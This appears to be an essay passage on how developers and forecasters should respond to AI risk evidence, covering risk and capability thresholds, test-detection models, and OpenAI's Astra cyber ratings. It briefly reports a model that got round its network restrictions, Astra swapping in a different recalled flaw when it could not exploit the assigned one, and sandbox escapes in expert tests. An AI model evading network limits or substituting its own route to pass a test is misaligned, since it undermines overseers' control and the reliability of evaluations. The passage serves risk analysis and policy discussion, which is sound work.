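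Here *p* has to be the probability of harm that the measure could prevent while in force. A company deciding whether to delay one model for a month can't use the median expert's 5% estimate for all AI by 2100, because most of that risk comes from other models and later years. The rule also works badly for extinction because, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn, even a tiny guessed probability would justify almost any measure.

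A temporary measure can be better than either acting fully or doing nothing. Suppose the forecaster at 0.3% can order another test, which will show whether the right figure is 1% or 0.1%. For these to average 0.3%, the chance of 1% must be two in nine. If she acts now, her expected gain is $2.4 billion − $2 billion, or $0.4 billion. If she waits, she will act only if the figure is 1%, in which case the full measure costs $2 billion and prevents $8 billion of expected loss. Her expected gain from waiting is therefore 2/9 × $6 billion, or about $1.3 billion. So it is worth paying up to about $0.9 billion in total for the test and a temporary measure that prevents the harm until the result arrives.

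### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers mostly decide in advance which test results they will act on. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has committed to take specified measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours.

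*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Evaluators would test for that capability.

With the inputs in Righetti's bioterrorism model, each percentage point that AI adds to graduates' success in the laboratory adds about 0.03 points to the annual probability of an epidemic. If a government would accept an increase of 0.1 points, the capability threshold would be an uplift of about 3 points. But if graduates' intent were ten times higher, which is within Righetti's range, the threshold would be about 0.3 points, far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

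This uncertainty is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want decisions to rely mostly on capability thresholds for now, with risk thresholds as one consideration among several. They also worry that companies will produce low estimates of risk to stay under a limit. One remedy they mention is to have different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. But SaferAI's work suggests that people who estimate steps separately may be imagining different attacks.

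The case for stating a risk threshold anyway is that every capability threshold implies a view about acceptable risk. If a company never states that view, it may tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing. It can also decide after a test that whatever risk it found is acceptable. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

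Applying a risk threshold doesn't always require a precise estimate. For the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The LEAP experts' median estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 implies that an average person's yearly risk of dying in one is at least one in 15,000. This falls between the two nuclear limits, and would still do so if the estimate were 60 times too high. The comparison is loose because the nuclear limits apply to a single plant, but it shows that people can disagree widely about a risk and still agree on a duty to reduce it.

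### Tests that notice too late

A capability threshold is useful only if tests show when a model has crossed it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how tests could fail to show this. The paper puts all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10 and assumes that AI becomes steadily more dangerous. The evaluators' estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

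If tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per level, the chance that they still have not detected it when AI is *d* levels past the threshold is e^(−*kd*). The table gives the results for a threshold at level 5 with AI at level 10. The strong tests have four times the detection rate of the weak ones.

| | Crossing missed | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests at every level | 8% | 1.5 levels |
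| Strong tests at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| Weak tests, with very little testing above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 levels |
| Strong tests, with very little testing above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 levels |

When testing above level 6 almost stops, the delay for weak tests appears shorter only because it excludes the crossings that nobody detects. If the threshold is above the point where testing almost stops, even the developer with strong tests misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

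The evaluators' estimate is also too low on average. With constant testing, the shortfall settles at about 1/*k* levels, which is two levels for the weak tests. If a developer using those tests wants to act at level 5, it should therefore act when its estimate reaches 3. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate and tests for much greater dangers, since either kind alone leaves a gap.

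In the simulations, tests never give false alarms, so the estimates of danger were bound to be too low. Real tests can also overstate danger. The simulations measure danger on a single scale, although a real model can be excellent at hacking and poor at virology. The simulations are better evidence about where to add tests than about how large a safety margin to use.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

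OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has capability thresholds called High and Critical. In biology, High means a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as "precautionarily treated as High" because it passed three of four tests. Astra refused many test questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a success.

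| Test | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test only because refusals were counted as successes. This adjustment is sensible for deciding on safeguards, because someone might get past the refusals. But it makes the 90% an upper bound, and a forecaster who treated it as a measurement would overestimate what the test had shown. The rating is also weak evidence about the long-run risk, because it records what OpenAI couldn't safely dismiss.

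OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking. Before any model had met its High threshold for hacking ability, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could meet it. A model meets this threshold if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the software's makers, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

The Critical level is much more demanding. A model has to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and experts'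 assessments. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The announcement gave no date for reviewing these measures.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it monitors. After the Hugging Face breach, the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

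On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. That score was partly a false alarm, of a kind the simulations didn't include. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

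This is strong evidence of skill, but the announcement leaves unclear how success against a browser and an operating system meets the condition about "many" critical systems. Given that doubt, OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution when deciding on safeguards. A forecaster should use the attacks Astra carried out as her evidence, because the "Critical" label adds no further information.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no probability of harm before or after the tests. Readers can therefore see how the result changed OpenAI's safeguards, but not how much it changed the company's view of long-run risk.

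### Anthropic's reports and the changes since October

Anthropic publishes test results and an overall judgement in a system card when it releases a model. Its risk reports come closer to showing how its estimate changed, since the misalignment grade rose from "very low" to "low". But the grades don't show how large the change was, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio Anthropic gave to the new evidence. For forecasters to use the change, Anthropic would need to give a range of probabilities for each grade and list how much each main result contributed.

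Both companies' practices have changed since October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company has started to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for documentation of this kind before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A safety case would be a good place to explain how a test result changed the overall judgement, if OpenAI published that part.

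Outsiders may be able to check more of this reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the delay as a sign of an undisclosed one.

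On 30 November, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the limits could move as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

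Perplexity is less direct evidence of potential harm than a hacking test result, because a model can predict text well without being able to attack anything. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold might be a reasonable signal to start more testing, but it would be a poor basis for revising an estimated probability of catastrophe.

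### Acting too early and acting too late

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting on weak evidence may commit them to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

Critics of precaution worry that temporary measures will become permanent, and OpenAI's biology rating gives them some support. The company announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold, and it still described the rating as precautionary 15 months later. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies of uplift may change the rating, but it sets no date and doesn't say what result would be enough. It also thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated. A test that every new model passes can never give a reason to lift a precaution, so a developer that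 wants its measures to be temporary needs tests that a harmless model would fail.

Other precautions did end. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got round its network restrictions. That pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Some changes have stayed, such as keeping frontier training off the live internet. The incidents gave OpenAI good reasons to keep them, so they don't show that the temporary approach failed. The objection is strongest where a measure continues only because nobody has to justify it again.

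Waiting is also risky, because good evidence about people takes a long time to collect. The laboratory trial with novices ended in August 2025, but its results came out in 2026, when better models were already available. Because downloadable models catch up so quickly, a government that waits a year for a trial may find that anyone can download a model with the ability being tested. A company can release a delayed model later, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to act early when a short delay would do little harm and the release can't be undone. It is a much weaker reason for a burdensome measure with no end date.

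### Scheduled and triggered revision

A panel running a standing assessment can revise its estimate on fixed dates or whenever an important result arrives. Fixed dates let the panel consider results together, notice which of them measure the same skill, and take into account the months without important results. They also delay revisions, which is why the International AI Safety Report added an interim update.

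Revising only after important results can push an estimate steadily upwards, because reassuring results often don't attract the attention that alarming ones do. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5%. A test has a 20% chance of an alarming result, which should raise her estimate to 9%, and an 80% chance of a reassuring one, which should lower it to 4%. If five independent tests of this strength produce one alarming result and four reassuring ones, her estimate should end at about 3.7%, but it will end at 9% if she revises only after the alarming one.

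A panel can avoid most of this by taking measures as soon as results arrive and waiting until the next fixed date to make most changes to the estimate. It should make an exception when a revision would change a decision that can't wait. In the $2 billion example, the panel should meet early for a move from 0.2% to 0.3% but not for one from 5% to 7%.

### A record of what changed

The panel can record the decision to act and the change in belief in separate entries. The example below uses OpenAI's August announcement, but the review date and the estimates are invented.

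| Entry | 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding | Preliminary tests and experts' assessments can't rule out that Astra meets the Critical threshold for hacking. |
| Provisional measure | Pause internal work with Astra that doesn't meet the stricter controls. Review on 1 September, and end the pause then unless someone makes a new case for it. |
| Proposed change to the estimate | Raise the probability of catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 5.2% (likelihood ratio 1.05). |
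| Reasons | The panel already expected a model this capable in 2026. The tests are preliminary and come from the developer. |

With separate entries, nobody has to exaggerate the long-run risk to justify a pause, or deny that the risk has risen to avoid one. Forecasters are also less likely to count the same evidence twice, by raising the estimate after the result and again because the developer paused. A forecaster who had expected the developer to carry on might lower her estimate slightly after the pause, but she should record that change separately, with its own reason.

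On 1 September, the panel would add an entry confirming that Astra met the threshold. If certainty about this warrants a total likelihood ratio of 1.06, the new entry gets a ratio of only 1.06/1.05, or about 1.01, because the panel has already applied 1.05. The estimate would barely change, even if the panel decided the same day to make the stricter controls permanent.
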